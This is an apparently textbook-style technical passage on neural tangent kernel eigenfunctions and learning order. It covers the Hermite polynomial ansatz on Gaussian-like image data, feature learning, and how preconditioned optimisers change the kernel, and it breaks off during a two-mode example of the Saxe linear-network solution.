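$$\phi_\alpha(x)=\prod_i h_{\alpha_i}(z_i),\qquad \lambda_\alpha=c_{|\alpha|}\prod_i\gamma_i^{\alpha_i},$$

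where $\alpha_i$ is the degree in component $i$ and $|\alpha|$ is the total degree. For example, $z_1h_2(z_3)$ has degree 3 and eigenvalue $c_3\gamma_1\gamma_3^2$.

This claim implies that the eigenvalues depend on the data only through the covariance, and that all rotation-invariant kernels have nearly the same eigenfunctions on a given dataset. If all $d$ components have variance $1/d$, every polynomial of degree $\ell$ has eigenvalue $c_\ell/d^\ell$, which agrees with the result for spheres. If the variances are unequal, polynomials of the same degree can have different eigenvalues.

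### Deriving the formula with one input

Take a single input $x$ from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance $\gamma$, and the squared exponential kernel with width $w$. Expanding the square gives

$$e^{-(x-x')^2/2w^2}=e^{-x^2/2w^2}\,e^{-x'^2/2w^2}\Big(1+\frac{xx'}{w^2}+\frac{(xx')^2}{2w^4}+\dots\Big).$$

If the kernel is much wider than the data ($w^2\gg\gamma$), the two factors in front are close to 1 and each term in the bracket is much smaller than the one before, so we can build the eigenfunctions one term at a time.

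- The constant term dominates. On its own, it turns any function into that function's average, so the first eigenfunction is $\phi_0=1$, with eigenvalue about 1.
- The next term contains $x$, which averages to zero and is therefore already orthogonal to the constant. Rescaling it to mean square 1 gives $\phi_1=x/\sqrt\gamma$, with eigenvalue $\gamma/w^2$.
- The term after that contains $x^2$, which has average $\gamma$ and so overlaps with the constant. Subtracting the overlap and rescaling gives $\phi_2=(x^2/\gamma-1)/\sqrt2$, which is $h_2$. The two earlier terms contribute nothing to its eigenvalue, because $\phi_2$ is orthogonal to both 1 and $x$. The $x^2$ term contributes

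$$\frac{1}{2w^4}\big(\mathbb E[x^2\phi_2(x)]\big)^2=\frac{1}{2w^4}\big(\sqrt2\,\gamma\big)^2=\frac{\gamma^2}{w^4}.$$

The Gram–Schmidt process subtracts from each new function its overlap with the earlier ones. It produces the Hermite polynomials when applied to $1,x,x^2,\dots$ under a Gaussian distribution. The eigenvalue for degree $\ell$ is about $(\gamma/w^2)^\ell$, which is the ansatz with $c_\ell=w^{-2\ell}$.

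This case also has an exact solution, in which each eigenvalue is a fixed fraction $\rho$ of the previous one, where $\rho$ satisfies $\rho/(1-\rho)^2=\gamma/w^2$. If $w^2=10\gamma$, the exact fraction is 0.084 and the approximation gives 0.1. If $w^2=\gamma$, the exact fraction is 0.38, but the approximation gives 1, so the predicted eigenvalues never decrease.

The Gaussian distribution only determines which polynomials are orthogonal. If the inputs are uniformly distributed over an interval, the same steps give the Legendre polynomials. This suggests that on data that are not quite Gaussian, the eigenfunctions may still be polynomials built up degree by degree, but not exactly the Hermite polynomials.

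### When a quadratic term comes before a linear one

With two components, the order depends on both the degree of each polynomial and the variances of the components in it. The table lists the eigenvalues for all polynomials up to degree two, without a factor they all share. It uses the squared exponential kernel with $w^2=10$, a strong component with variance $\gamma_1=1$, and two choices of the weak component's variance.

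| Polynomial | Eigenvalue | Weak variance 0.2 | Weak variance 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1$ | $1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $z_1$ | $\gamma_1/w^2$ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| $z_2$ | $\gamma_2/w^2$ | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| $h_2(z_1)$ | $\gamma_1^2/w^4$ | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| $z_1z_2$ | $\gamma_1\gamma_2/w^4$ | 0.002 | 0.0004 |
| $h_2(z_2)$ | $\gamma_2^2/w^4$ | 0.0004 | 0.000016 |

When the weak variance is 0.2, both linear terms come before every quadratic one. When it is 0.04, the quadratic term in the strong component overtakes the linear term in the weak one, and a fixed kernel learns it 2.5 times as fast. In general, this happens when

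$$c_2\gamma_1^2>c_1\gamma_2,$$

which for this kernel means $\gamma_2<\gamma_1^2/w^2$, or 0.1 here. For images, a network may thus learn a curved dependence on overall brightness before a simple linear dependence on some fine detail.

The scale of the data also affects the order of learning. Doubling every pixel value multiplies $\gamma_1^2$ by 16 but $\gamma_2$ only by 4, which favours the quadratic term. Whitening, a common preparation step that rescales the components to equal variance, removes the effect of the covariance, so the order depends only on degree.

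Unequal variances also change how many examples it takes to learn a target. On a sphere, learning a degree-$m$ target takes about $d^m$ examples. Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro (2026), in *Learning between the peaks*, studied Gaussian data with total variance 1 in which the variance of component $j$ falls as $j^{-a}$, with $a$ between 0 and 1. The strongest component then has variance of order $d^{-(1-a)}$ instead of $1/d$, so a degree-$m$ polynomial of that component has an eigenvalue of order $d^{-m(1-a)}$. The eigenvalue threshold for learning from $n$ examples is of order $1/n$, so about $d^{m(1-a)}$ examples are enough. With $a=\tfrac12$, a quadratic target in the strongest components takes about $d$ examples instead of $d^2$. A target spread over most of the components still takes about $d^m$.

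### What theorems cover

For Gaussian data, Karkada and colleagues proved the ansatz in two limits. It holds for the squared exponential kernel as the width grows, and for kernels that depend only on the inner product as the ratio $c_{\ell+1}/c_\ell$ shrinks to zero at every degree. In both limits the kernel approaches a constant, but the theorems also give the relative sizes of the remaining eigenvalues, which determine what the learner recovers after the constant.

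Rizzi and colleagues assumed many effective dimensions instead of rapidly falling coefficients. They proved the eigenvalue formula for polynomial kernels of the inner product and showed that the test-error formula applies in their setting. Simulations support their conjecture that the Hermite polynomials can be used in place of the true eigenfunctions, but neither paper proves any results for photographs.

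### Tests on images

Karkada and colleagues tested the ansatz directly by comparing its predictions with numerically computed eigenvalues and eigenfunctions in four settings. Effective dimension here means $(\sum_i\gamma_i)^2/\sum_i\gamma_i^2$, which equals the number of components if their variances are equal and approaches 1 if one component dominates.

| Kernel | Data | Effective dimension | Preparation |
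|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | Synthetic Gaussian, 200 coordinates | 7 | None |
| Squared exponential | CIFAR-5m | 9 | None |
| Laplace | SVHN | 21 | Partial whitening, equal lengths |
| ReLU NTK | ImageNet at 32 × 32 pixels | 40 | Partial whitening, equal lengths |

CIFAR-5m contains more than five million images that a generative model produced to imitate the CIFAR-10 photographs. SVHN contains more than 600,000 digits from photographs of house numbers.

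Eigenfunctions with nearly equal eigenvalues cannot be compared one by one, so the researchers grouped eigenfunctions with similar eigenvalues and measured how much each predicted group overlapped with each computed one. In all four settings, the predicted and computed eigenvalues agreed closely, and each group overlapped mainly with its counterpart. The largest discrepancies were among the smallest eigenvalues, and the researchers attribute most of that error to the finite sample used in the numerical computation.

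For the Laplace kernel and the NTK, this success was on real images adjusted to suit the formula. Partial whitening raises the effective dimension, and scaling every image to the same length makes the expansion in $c_\ell$ exact. The NTK test also used a bias variance three times the weight variance, which has an effect similar to widening the squared exponential kernel. Only the squared exponential kernel was accurate on unadjusted images.

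They then predicted learning curves for kernel regression, which requires the target coefficients as well as the eigenvalues. Estimating each coefficient by averaging the product of the labels and the Hermite polynomial overestimates some coefficients on real images, because the polynomials are not exactly orthogonal there and the averages count part of the target twice. They removed the overlaps with the Gram–Schmidt process, using 30,000 polynomials and 80,000 labelled images. This measurement does not depend on the kernel, so the same coefficients can be used for many kernels.

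The targets included single polynomials of the principal components and real binary labels, such as vehicles versus animals on CIFAR-5m and even versus odd digits on SVHN. In the chosen settings, the predicted curves closely followed the measured test errors. For polynomial targets on ImageNet, the theory also predicted the number of examples needed to halve the error, including the constant factor as well as the rate of growth. Setting all the variances equal gave very different predicted curves, so the predictions depend strongly on the covariance.

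According to the paper's abstract, the theory's inputs are the covariance and a polynomial decomposition of the target. For real labels, the decomposition requires tens of thousands of labelled images, and removing the overlaps requires more information about the images than their covariance. The method explains the shape of a learning curve but cannot forecast the curve from a small sample.

### Where the formula breaks down

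The derivation works only if each degree dominates the next, which requires $c_{\ell+1}\gamma_1\ll c_\ell$. For the squared exponential kernel, the width $w$ must be much larger than the spread of the data along its strongest component. Karkada and colleagues narrowed the kernel on synthetic data with $\gamma_1\approx0.83$. Once $w$ fell to about 1, the formula overestimated the eigenvalues of high-degree polynomials, and the predicted groups of eigenfunctions no longer matched the computed ones. The approximate formula in the one-input example fails similarly at $w^2=\gamma$.

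The Laplace kernel and the ReLU NTK also require a high effective dimension. The formula uses only the kernel's values on a sphere, so the inputs need similar lengths. For Gaussian data, the variance of the squared length, divided by the square of its mean, is 2 over the effective dimension, so the lengths become more similar as the effective dimension grows. An effective dimension of about 20 was usually enough in the experiments. The squared exponential kernel worked at much lower effective dimensions because it is smooth where the two inputs coincide, whereas the Laplace kernel has a sharp peak there.

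Because of that lack of smoothness, $c_\ell$ for the Laplace kernel and the ReLU NTK eventually grows faster than any power $\gamma_1^\ell$ shrinks. The predicted eigenvalues therefore start to rise again at high degree, and their sum is infinite. Karkada and colleagues avoid this by cutting the formula off, usually between degree 5 and degree 10. They suspect that the formula behaves like certain series in physics whose first few terms are accurate even though the full sum diverges, but have not proved it.

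Finally, the data must be "Gaussian enough", a condition that nobody has defined precisely. The researchers plotted the distributions of the first four principal coordinates for four datasets and tested the formula on each with the same squared exponential kernel. The coordinates looked close to Gaussian for CIFAR-10, less so for SVHN, even less so for MNIST, and not at all for a table of mushroom characteristics. The formula became less accurate in the same order. On the mushroom data, it still gave the rough trend of the eigenvalues, but the numbers were wrong.

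So the Hermite formula works better on complicated photographs than on simple handwritten digits, probably because each principal coordinate of a photograph adds up many varied influences, which tends to make its distribution more Gaussian. Although the formula fails on MNIST, the learning-curve equations can still hold there. Canatar and colleagues predicted MNIST learning curves well using eigenfunctions they computed numerically.

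### What convolutional networks lose

A rotation-invariant kernel depends only on the lengths and inner products of its inputs, so it is unaffected by rotating the space of pixel values or by reordering the pixels of every image in the same way. Reordering the pixels also reorders the entries of each principal component but does not change its variance, and a fully connected network in the fixed-kernel regime learns exactly as well as before. For such a network, whether two pixels are neighbours matters only through their statistical relationship in the data.

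A convolutional network's kernel depends on which pixels are neighbours. Two products of the same degree can therefore have different eigenvalues, as in the example of inputs arranged in a ring, and the covariance and one coefficient per degree cannot account for that difference. Without rotation invariance, we have no reason to expect the eigenfunctions to be Hermite polynomials of the principal components or to be the same for different kernels, so we can no longer use one decomposition of the target for all kernels. We can still compute the eigenfunctions numerically, with the drawbacks described above.

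### The same order on a different timetable

The ansatz describes a fixed kernel, but Karkada and colleagues found the same order in networks whose kernels change during training. They trained fully connected ReLU networks with three layers of weights and 8,192 units per hidden layer. Each network had a single Hermite polynomial as its target and received new examples at every step. The inputs were either Gaussian data with 200 coordinates or CIFAR-5m images, and the weights and learning rates were scaled to produce feature learning. In a separate check with ten coordinates, the first-layer weights concentrated on the coordinates that the target used, as expected with feature learning.

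Each network's learning time is the number of steps it took for the squared error to fall to 0.1, multiplied by the learning rate. The eigenvalues came from the ansatz, with degree coefficients from a ReLU NTK at initialization. Polynomials with smaller eigenvalues took longer to learn, and the order closely matched the prediction.

The measured times grew only as $1/\sqrt\lambda$, rather than as $1/\lambda$, the scaling expected with a fixed kernel. With a fixed kernel, the squared error in a component of size 1 is $e^{-2\lambda t}$, which reaches 0.1 at $t=1.15/\lambda$. The researchers could also move the networks into the lazy regime or further into the feature-learning regime by changing the output multiplier.

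| Regime | Training time grows as | Slowdown if the eigenvalue is 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Lazy | $\lambda^{-1}$ | 100 times |
| Feature learning | $\lambda^{-1/2}$ | 10 times |
| Extreme feature learning | about $\lambda^{-0.4}$ | about 6 times |

Any rule in which training time rises as the eigenvalue falls gives the same learning order. The experiment therefore supports the order predicted from the initial kernel, but it rules out the exponential law for these networks, because small-eigenvalue components catch up much faster than the law predicts. The exponent of $-1/2$ stayed the same when the researchers varied the width, depth, learning rate, batch size and covariance. They suspect that the value of $-0.4$ depends on such choices.

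Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026), in *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs*, offer a reason for the square root. They replace a two-layer network with a simpler model that has a trained linear map, a fixed expansion into polynomials and trained output weights. For the target $z_i$, the model reduces to two numbers: $a$, the strength with which the first layer passes on component $i$, and $b$, the output weight. It learns the amount $sab$ of the target, where $s=\sqrt{c_1\gamma_i}$ is the square root of the eigenvalue in the ansatz. Gradient flow gives

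$$\frac{da}{dt}=(1-sab)\,s\,b,\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=(1-sab)\,s\,a.$$

If $a$ stays at its starting value $a_0$, the learned amount approaches 1 at the rate $s^2a_0^2$, which is proportional to the eigenvalue, as in the fixed-kernel law. If both numbers train, growth in each speeds up the other, and early in training they grow exponentially at the rate $s$. The learning time is then about

$$\frac1s\ln\frac{2}{\sqrt s\,a_0},$$

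which is proportional to $1/\sqrt\lambda$ apart from the logarithm. Quadratic targets also give a time proportional to $1/\sqrt\lambda$. For them the model makes a finer prediction, that $h_2(z_i)$ takes $\sqrt2$ times fewer steps than a product $z_iz_j$ with the same eigenvalue, and trained two-layer networks agreed.

Turnbull and colleagues acknowledge that the model does not follow from a rigorous approximation of the network. They tested learning times only for linear and quadratic targets because higher degrees would have taken too long to train. The model also treats all hidden units alike, and its predictions are less accurate for targets on which different units specialise strongly.

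Training each network on one polynomial doesn't show how a network learns a target that contains several. A fixed kernel would learn each component independently. In the feature-learning regime, however, learning $z_1$ strengthens the first layer's response to that component, which can also speed up the learning of $z_1z_2$. Turnbull and colleagues trained two-layer networks on $z_1+z_1z_2$ and on $z_1+z_1z_2+z_1z_2z_3$. The loss fell in two and three steps respectively, at roughly the times their model predicted. These steps appeared only when the variances of the components differed greatly, by a factor of about 1,000 in the two-term case.

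## Where the fixed-kernel order holds and fails in finite networks

The initial kernel can be used to predict which components of the target are harder for a real network to learn, how long each component takes, and how accurate the network is on new inputs after training. Any of these predictions can fail while the others hold. In the experiments on Hermite polynomials, for example, the predicted order of difficulty still held under feature learning, but the predicted learning times did not.

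### Photographs relabelled with eigenfunctions

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, tested the ranking and the final accuracy together. They computed the eigenvectors of an untrained network's empirical NTK on all 60,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. They then replaced each photograph's label with the sign of the $j$th eigenvector at that photograph. Each $j$ gives a two-class task on the same images, and the tasks get harder for the kernel as $j$ increases.

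They used a small fully connected network, a small convolutional network (LeNet) and a deep residual network (ResNet18). On each task they trained both the network and its linearization, the first-order approximation around the starting parameters, whose kernel cannot change.

The ranking held for both the networks and their linearizations, with validation accuracy falling as $j$ rose. The networks also took more steps to fit the later eigenvectors, and their parameters moved further. Accuracy followed the same trend when Adam, an optimiser that gives each parameter its own step size, replaced stochastic gradient descent, and when MNIST digits replaced the photographs.

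The linearized and real networks differed in accuracy, and on the relabelled photographs the linearized ones did much better. In these tasks the initial kernel already suits the target, so changing it brings little benefit and can do harm. Earlier comparisons had suggested that a network improves its kernel by changing it, but they mostly used ordinary image labels, on which networks beat their kernels.

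A further test supports this explanation. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on the 400th eigenvector, then fitted the same task again using the trained network's kernel, held fixed. This kernel fitted the training labels much faster than the initial kernel, but its test accuracy was much lower, about the same as the network's. The change in the kernel therefore accounts for both the network's speed and its poor accuracy.

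These targets favour the kernel by design, and the size and direction of the gap depend on the task. On MNIST, the accuracy curves of LeNet and its linearization crossed near the 500th eigenvector. In separating the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the other five, some networks clearly beat their linearizations, but mostly with large training sets. The researchers also used the initial kernel to rank tasks in which a flat boundary separates two classes of synthetic data. Convolutional networks followed that ranking too, but were far more accurate than their linearizations.

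Taking signs also alters the target slightly. The relabelled target has an inner product of about 0.78 with the normalized eigenvector, so about 61% of its mean square lies in that eigenvector and the rest in others. No single eigenvalue gives the learning time of such a mixture. *General Frequency Principle for Linear Approximation Classes* (2026) analyses the same problem for waves that are not eigenfunctions. If a share $w_j$ of the wave's learnable part lies in eigenfunction $j$, the fraction left after $t$ steps is

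$$\sum_j w_j\,(1-\eta\lambda_j)^t.$$

Suppose a wave is split equally between an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 1 and one with eigenvalue 0.01. With small steps, learning 90% of the wave takes about 161 units of time. An estimate based on the average eigenvalue, 0.505, would be less than 5 units.

### How accuracy improves with data

Comparing learners at one sample size can mislead, because which learner is better may change as the sample grows. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, therefore compared rates of improvement. They trained a convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, using squared loss and the parameter scaling that gives a fixed kernel at infinite width. They fitted a power law, $n^{-\beta}$, to the test error, where $n$ is the sample size.

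| Learner | Exponent $\beta$ | Increase in data that halves the error |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical NTK at initialization | 0.185 | 42 times |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | 26 times |
| Network | 0.307 | 10 times |

The learning-curve equations could be exact for these kernels and still give the wrong exponent for the network. The predicted timing of learning also failed early. In a run on 64,000 images, the network's test error stayed close to that of its initial kernel for only about 140 batches, roughly half an epoch.

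*Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London and colleagues, 2025) finds that the gap in test error between a network and its NTK depends strongly on the target. On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network and its NTK performed similarly up to about 10,000 examples. On staircase functions, such as $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$, where each term multiplies the previous one by a new input, the network's error fell below the NTK's after about 1,000 examples and became orders of magnitude smaller.

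They also asked whether the amount of change in a network's kernel predicts how much the network gains, so they trained networks on true labels and on randomly shuffled ones. Shuffled labels contain no pattern that carries over to new inputs, so a measure of useful features should differ between the two cases.

For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the kernel changed by similar amounts with true and shuffled labels. On staircase functions, true labels produced more change once the sample reached about 3,000 examples, but rescaling the network's output by a factor of 100 removed that difference and hardly changed the test error. A measure based on the last hidden layer also did not distinguish true labels from shuffled ones.

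Göring and colleagues conclude that the strength of feature learning is decoupled from generalization, meaning that the amount of change in the kernel does not show whether the change helps. Their evidence supports this for the measures they tried, and it agrees with the result on the relabelled photographs, where a changing kernel lowered accuracy. Feature learning still matters, since their own staircase results show very large gains over the fixed kernel.

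### Width

Vyas and colleagues measured exponents of 0.276, 0.307 and 0.279 for a network at widths of 16, 64 and 1,024, all well above the 0.213 of the infinite-width kernel. These results contradict a view that the infinite-width theorems might suggest, that an ordinary network is a slightly noisy version of the kernel and that more width would improve it by removing the noise.

With the training set fixed at 4,000 images, the empirical NTK kept improving as width grew. The network improved at first, but then its accuracy fell toward that of the infinite-width kernel. In these experiments, the fixed-kernel theory therefore described the network better as the network's accuracy fell. This result applies to the NTK scaling. Other scalings allow feature learning at any width, so widening those networks does not necessarily bring them closer to a fixed kernel.

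### Classification losses

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy loss. With two classes, the network's output $f$ gives a probability $p=1/(1+e^{-f})$, and the difference between $p$ and the 0/1 label $y$ replaces the residual:

$$\frac{df(x)}{dt}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n K(x,x_i)\,(p_i-y_i).$$

While the outputs are near zero, $p$ is close to $\tfrac12+f/4$. Write $c_j$ for the coefficient of eigenvector $j$ in the labels, coded as $\pm1$, and $a_j$ for the amount of it in the output. Then

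$$\frac{da_j}{dt}\approx-\lambda_j\Big(\frac{a_j}{4}-\frac{c_j}{2}\Big),$$

so components with larger eigenvalues still come first. As the outputs grow, the slope of $p$, which is $p(1-p)$, becomes smaller on confidently classified examples than on doubtful ones. The components then affect each other, even if the kernel is constant.

Late in training the kernel cannot stay constant either. A predicted probability reaches exactly 0 or 1 only if the output is infinite, so the output and the parameters keep growing. Yu, Tian and Chen (2025) proved in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* that in fully connected and residual networks of any finite width, the empirical NTK eventually moves away from its infinite-width limit by at least a fixed amount. The theorem concerns unlimited training time, so a wide network can still follow the fixed kernel over a limited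 period.

Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, found two ways to keep the kernel nearly constant throughout training. One is to penalize the parameters' distance from their starting values, rather than from zero as ordinary weight decay does. The other is label smoothing, which gives every class a positive target probability. With either method, a sufficiently wide network stays close to its linearization at all times, and the error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the width.

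Label smoothing also makes the components evolve independently again near the end of training. If the target probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, the ideal outputs are $\pm2.94$, and the slope of $p$ at those outputs is 0.0475 for every training example. The remaining error in component $j$ then decays at the rate $0.0475\lambda_j$. The order is the same as under squared loss, but the last stage is about 21 times slower.

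### Large steps

With a fixed kernel, step sizes just below the stability limit of $2/\lambda_1$ change the order in which patterns are learned. In the four-point example, a step size of 0.39 multiplies the errors in the three patterns by $-0.95$, $-0.17$ and $0.61$, so the constant pattern converges last despite having the largest eigenvalue.

Practical training often runs near this limit, which is called the edge of stability. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) distinguishes three ranges of learning rate for a network trained on CIFAR-10: softening, sharpening and edge. Sharpening is a rise in the curvature of the loss. Under squared loss with small residuals, the largest curvature is close to the kernel's largest eigenvalue, so once sharpening begins, the kernel at initialization may no longer give the right stability limit.

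The step size also affects the network's accuracy, which would not happen in a fixed-kernel model trained to convergence with stable steps. In the dogs-and-horses task, raising the learning rate threefold increased the network's exponent from 0.307 to 0.333, and lowering it tenfold reduced the exponent to 0.262. Even 0.262 is higher than either kernel's exponent, so large steps explain only part of the gap. These experiments measured test error, not the order in which components were learned.

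### Optimisers that change the operator

With a preconditioning matrix $P$, the parameters move along $-P\nabla_\theta L$, and repeating the chain-rule derivation gives a new kernel:

$$K_P(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x)^\top P\,\nabla_\theta f(x').$$

The eigenvalues and eigenfunctions of $K_P$ determine the order, and those of the ordinary NTK do so only when $P$ is a multiple of the identity.

Let $M$ be the average of $\nabla_\theta f(x_i)\nabla_\theta f(x_i)^\top$ over the training set, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues as $\mathbf K/n$. If $P=M^p$, the eigenvectors on the training set stay the same and each rate $\lambda$ becomes $\lambda^{p+1}$. The Gauss–Newton method, with $p=-1$, makes all the rates equal. The Levenberg–Marquardt method uses $P=(M+\mu I)^{-1}$, where $\mu$ is a damping constant, and changes each rate $\lambda$ to $\lambda/(\lambda+\mu)$. The table shows the rates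 for the four-point patterns.

| Preconditioner | Constant | Two-and-two | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Levenberg–Marquardt, $\mu=1$ | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Gauss–Newton | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $M^{-2}$ | 0.20 | 0.33 | 1 |

Levenberg–Marquardt compresses the timetable without changing the ranking. The last preconditioner reverses the ranking.

In *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, Jiang, Voronin and colleagues (2026) tested these formulas by fitting a small network to a sum of three sine waves and tracking the error at ten frequencies. With Gauss–Newton, the error at all ten fell at nearly the same exponential rate. Levenberg–Marquardt gave results between those of Gauss–Newton and gradient descent. The advantage ended when the network left the fixed-kernel regime.

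Faster convergence came with lower final accuracy. On modular addition, a transformer trained with a version of Gauss–Newton reached 45% validation accuracy, compared with 100% for Adam. On MNIST, Levenberg–Marquardt shortened the delay between fitting the training set and doing well on new digits, but the final accuracy was lower. Switching to a variant of Adam after 2,000 steps recovered the lost accuracy.

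Jiang and colleagues suspect these preconditioners keep the network close to the fixed-kernel regime. The algebra partly supports this. With a constant kernel and squared loss, Levenberg–Marquardt and gradient descent reach the same final function if both train to convergence, because both move the parameters only along combinations of the training gradients. A difference in their final accuracy under squared loss therefore suggests the kernels changed differently or training stopped too soon.

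Most practical optimisers change the kernel's eigenfunctions. Adam rescales each parameter separately, and a single parameter usually contributes to several eigenfunctions. Suppose a model has two parameters with gradients $2\phi_1+\phi_2$ and $2\phi_1-\phi_2$. Its kernel has eigenfunctions $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$, with eigenvalues 8 and 2. If the optimiser multiplies the first parameter's step size by four, the leading eigenfunction becomes proportional to $\phi_1+0.35\,\phi_2$, with eigenvalue 22.1. Because Adam sets its step sizes from past gradients, which depend on the labels, two tasks with the same inputs but different labels can have different eigenfunctions. This cannot happen with gradient descent and a fixed kernel.

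*How Does Preconditioning Guide Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks?* (Yoshida and Nitanda, 2025) studies a first-layer preconditioner equal to the $p$th power of the data covariance. A principal component of variance $\gamma$ then has weight $\gamma^{p+1}$ in the similarities that the first layer passes on. Gradient descent corresponds to $p=0$, Adam roughly to $p=-0.5$, and second-order methods, which use the curvature of the loss, roughly to $p=-1$.

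For one ReLU unit trained on Gaussian data, they proved that every $p$ leads to the same final loss, but that a larger $p$ gives a solution more sensitive to high-variance components. The preconditioner can therefore change both which function the network learns and how soon it learns it.

An experiment on MNIST shows the practical effect. Each image contained faint noise with a pattern specific to its class, so a network could classify it by the digit (mostly high-variance components) or by the noise (low-variance components). Networks trained with each optimiser classified ordinary validation images almost perfectly. Those trained with gradient descent did better than those trained with second-order methods when the noise no longer matched the label, but worse when the digit no longer matched. The initial NTK alone would not reveal this difference.

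Muon, an optimiser now attracting much attention for training language models, raises the same issue. *Spectral Allocation* (2026) describes how gradient descent moves a weight matrix most along the directions with the largest singular values, whereas Muon moves it equally along all of them. In *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025), an idealised Muon learned the spectral components of the data at more even rates than gradient descent did.

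The benefit again depends on the task. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) reports that Muon performed better than AdamW, a common variant of Adam, on a small language model but worse on a small vision transformer. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) includes a task on which gradient descent generalized to an unseen case and Muon did not. Practical versions of Muon use approximations, and *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) examines when these make it lose its characteristic bias. The singular directions of a weight matrix are not eigenfunctions of the NTK, so none of these results establishes the order in which the eigenfunctions are learned.

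### Using an initial spectrum in practice

The safest use of an initial kernel is to compare tasks for one architecture, one set of inputs and one training method. This requires a score that includes the labels, and a simple one is the alignment

$$\alpha=\sum_j\lambda_jc_j^2=\big\|\mathbb E[f^*(x)\,\nabla_\theta f(x)]\big\|^2.$$

The expression on the right requires only an average of gradients weighted by the labels. The full kernel matrix takes much more compute. For a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, computing it took Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues up to 32 hours on four GPUs.

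A target with low alignment is reliably hard for the kernel to learn, but one with high alignment can still be hard. Suppose half of a target's mean square has eigenvalue 1 and the other half has eigenvalue 0.0001. Its alignment is 0.5, which looks good, but a fixed kernel would take thousands of units of time to learn the second half. When the exact fit matters, the coefficients in the small-eigenvalue components need to be considered along with the alignment.

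The initial spectrum is a poor guide to choosing between architectures. The table compares three networks on separating the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the rest. Its middle column gives the length of the label vector's projection onto the top 50 initial eigenvectors, divided by the label vector's length.

| Network | Labels along the top 50 eigenvectors | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 26.0% | 67.6% |
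| LeNet | 25.8% | 75.0% |
| ResNet18 | 22.7% | 81.4% |

The network with the worst initial alignment was the most accurate. The kernel's accuracy is also neither an upper nor a lower limit on the network's, since networks did better than the kernel on dogs and horses and worse on the relabelled photographs.

Eigenvalues can give actual training times only while the kernel is nearly constant. Outside that period, one could train on a few components, fit the relation between eigenvalue and training time, and use the fit to estimate times for other components under the same training method. The square-root law for Hermite polynomials suggests this approach. With a preconditioned optimiser, the eigenvalues should come from $K_P$.

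Some applications suit the method better than image classification does. *A Structured Dictionary Perspective on Implicit Neural Representations* (Yüce, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, 2021) studies networks that store a single image or other signal by mapping coordinates to values. They found that the overlap between the signal and the eigenfunctions of the initial NTK determines how well the network reconstructs it. A designer can change the input frequencies or starting parameters to fit the kind of signal before training begins.

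## How training changes the kernel and its eigenfunctions

When the kernel changes during training, we have to track the kernel and the network's output together, because each affects the other. A network with two layers of weights and no activation function is simple enough to solve exactly. It can compute only linear functions, but its output depends on products of weights, so its NTK changes as the weights do.

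### The equation for one mode

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved this case for inputs whitened to variance 1. The network computes $f(x)=W_2W_1x$ and may have several outputs. Under squared loss, training depends on the data only through the input-output correlation matrix $C$, the average of $yx^\top$ over the training set. Its singular value decomposition

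$$C=\sum_j s_j\,p_jq_j^\top$$

splits the task into modes. Mode $j$ links a direction $q_j$ in the inputs to a direction $p_j$ in the outputs, and its strength $s_j$ measures how strongly the two vary together.

Suppose the initial weights give each mode its own route through the hidden layer, with weight $a$ on the way in and weight $b$ on the way out. The network has then learned the amount $m=ab$ of the mode, and gradient flow gives

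$$\frac{da}{dt}=b\,(s-m),\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=a\,(s-m),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{dm}{dt}=(a^2+b^2)(s-m).$$

The last equation is the fixed-kernel law with a moving eigenvalue, because $a^2+b^2$ is the eigenvalue of the NTK for this mode. If $a=b$ at the start, the two stay equal, the eigenvalue is $2m$, and

$$\frac{dm}{dt}=2m\,(s-m).$$

Dividing by $m(s-m)$ and integrating shows that $\ln\frac{m}{s-m}$ grows steadily at the rate $2s$. Starting from $m_0$, the solution is

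$$m(t)=\frac{s}{1+(s/m_0-1)\,e^{-2st}}.$$

This is an S-shaped curve. At first, $m$ and the eigenvalue are both small and grow exponentially. As $m$ approaches $s$, the eigenvalue levels off at $2s$ and the remaining error decays exponentially. The network has learned half the mode at time $\ln(s/m_0-1)/(2s)$.

Here the labels help set the learning speed, unlike with a fixed kernel, because the strength $s$ depends on both the labels and the inputs. Two tasks on the same images can therefore have opposite learning orders, even with the same initial weights. If the initial weights are small, doubling all the labels roughly halves the learning time.

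For the linear Hermite polynomials, which had coefficient 1, the correlation strength is the square root of the component's variance. This is consistent with the square-root law for their learning times.

A different start puts this network in the fixed-kernel regime. Training never changes $a^2-b^2$. If $a=10$ and $b=0$, the eigenvalue starts at 100. To learn a mode of strength 3, $b$ only has to rise to about 0.3, which leaves the eigenvalue near 100.2. Other modes with the same start also keep eigenvalues close to 100, so the network learns them all at about the same speed, whatever their strengths.

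### Two modes, one after the other

Take two modes of strengths 3 and 1, both starting at $m_0=10^{-6}$.

| Time | Strong mode (target 3) | Weak mode (target 1) | Squared error left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.00005 | 9.1 |
| 2.5 | 1.56 | 0.0001 | 3.1 |
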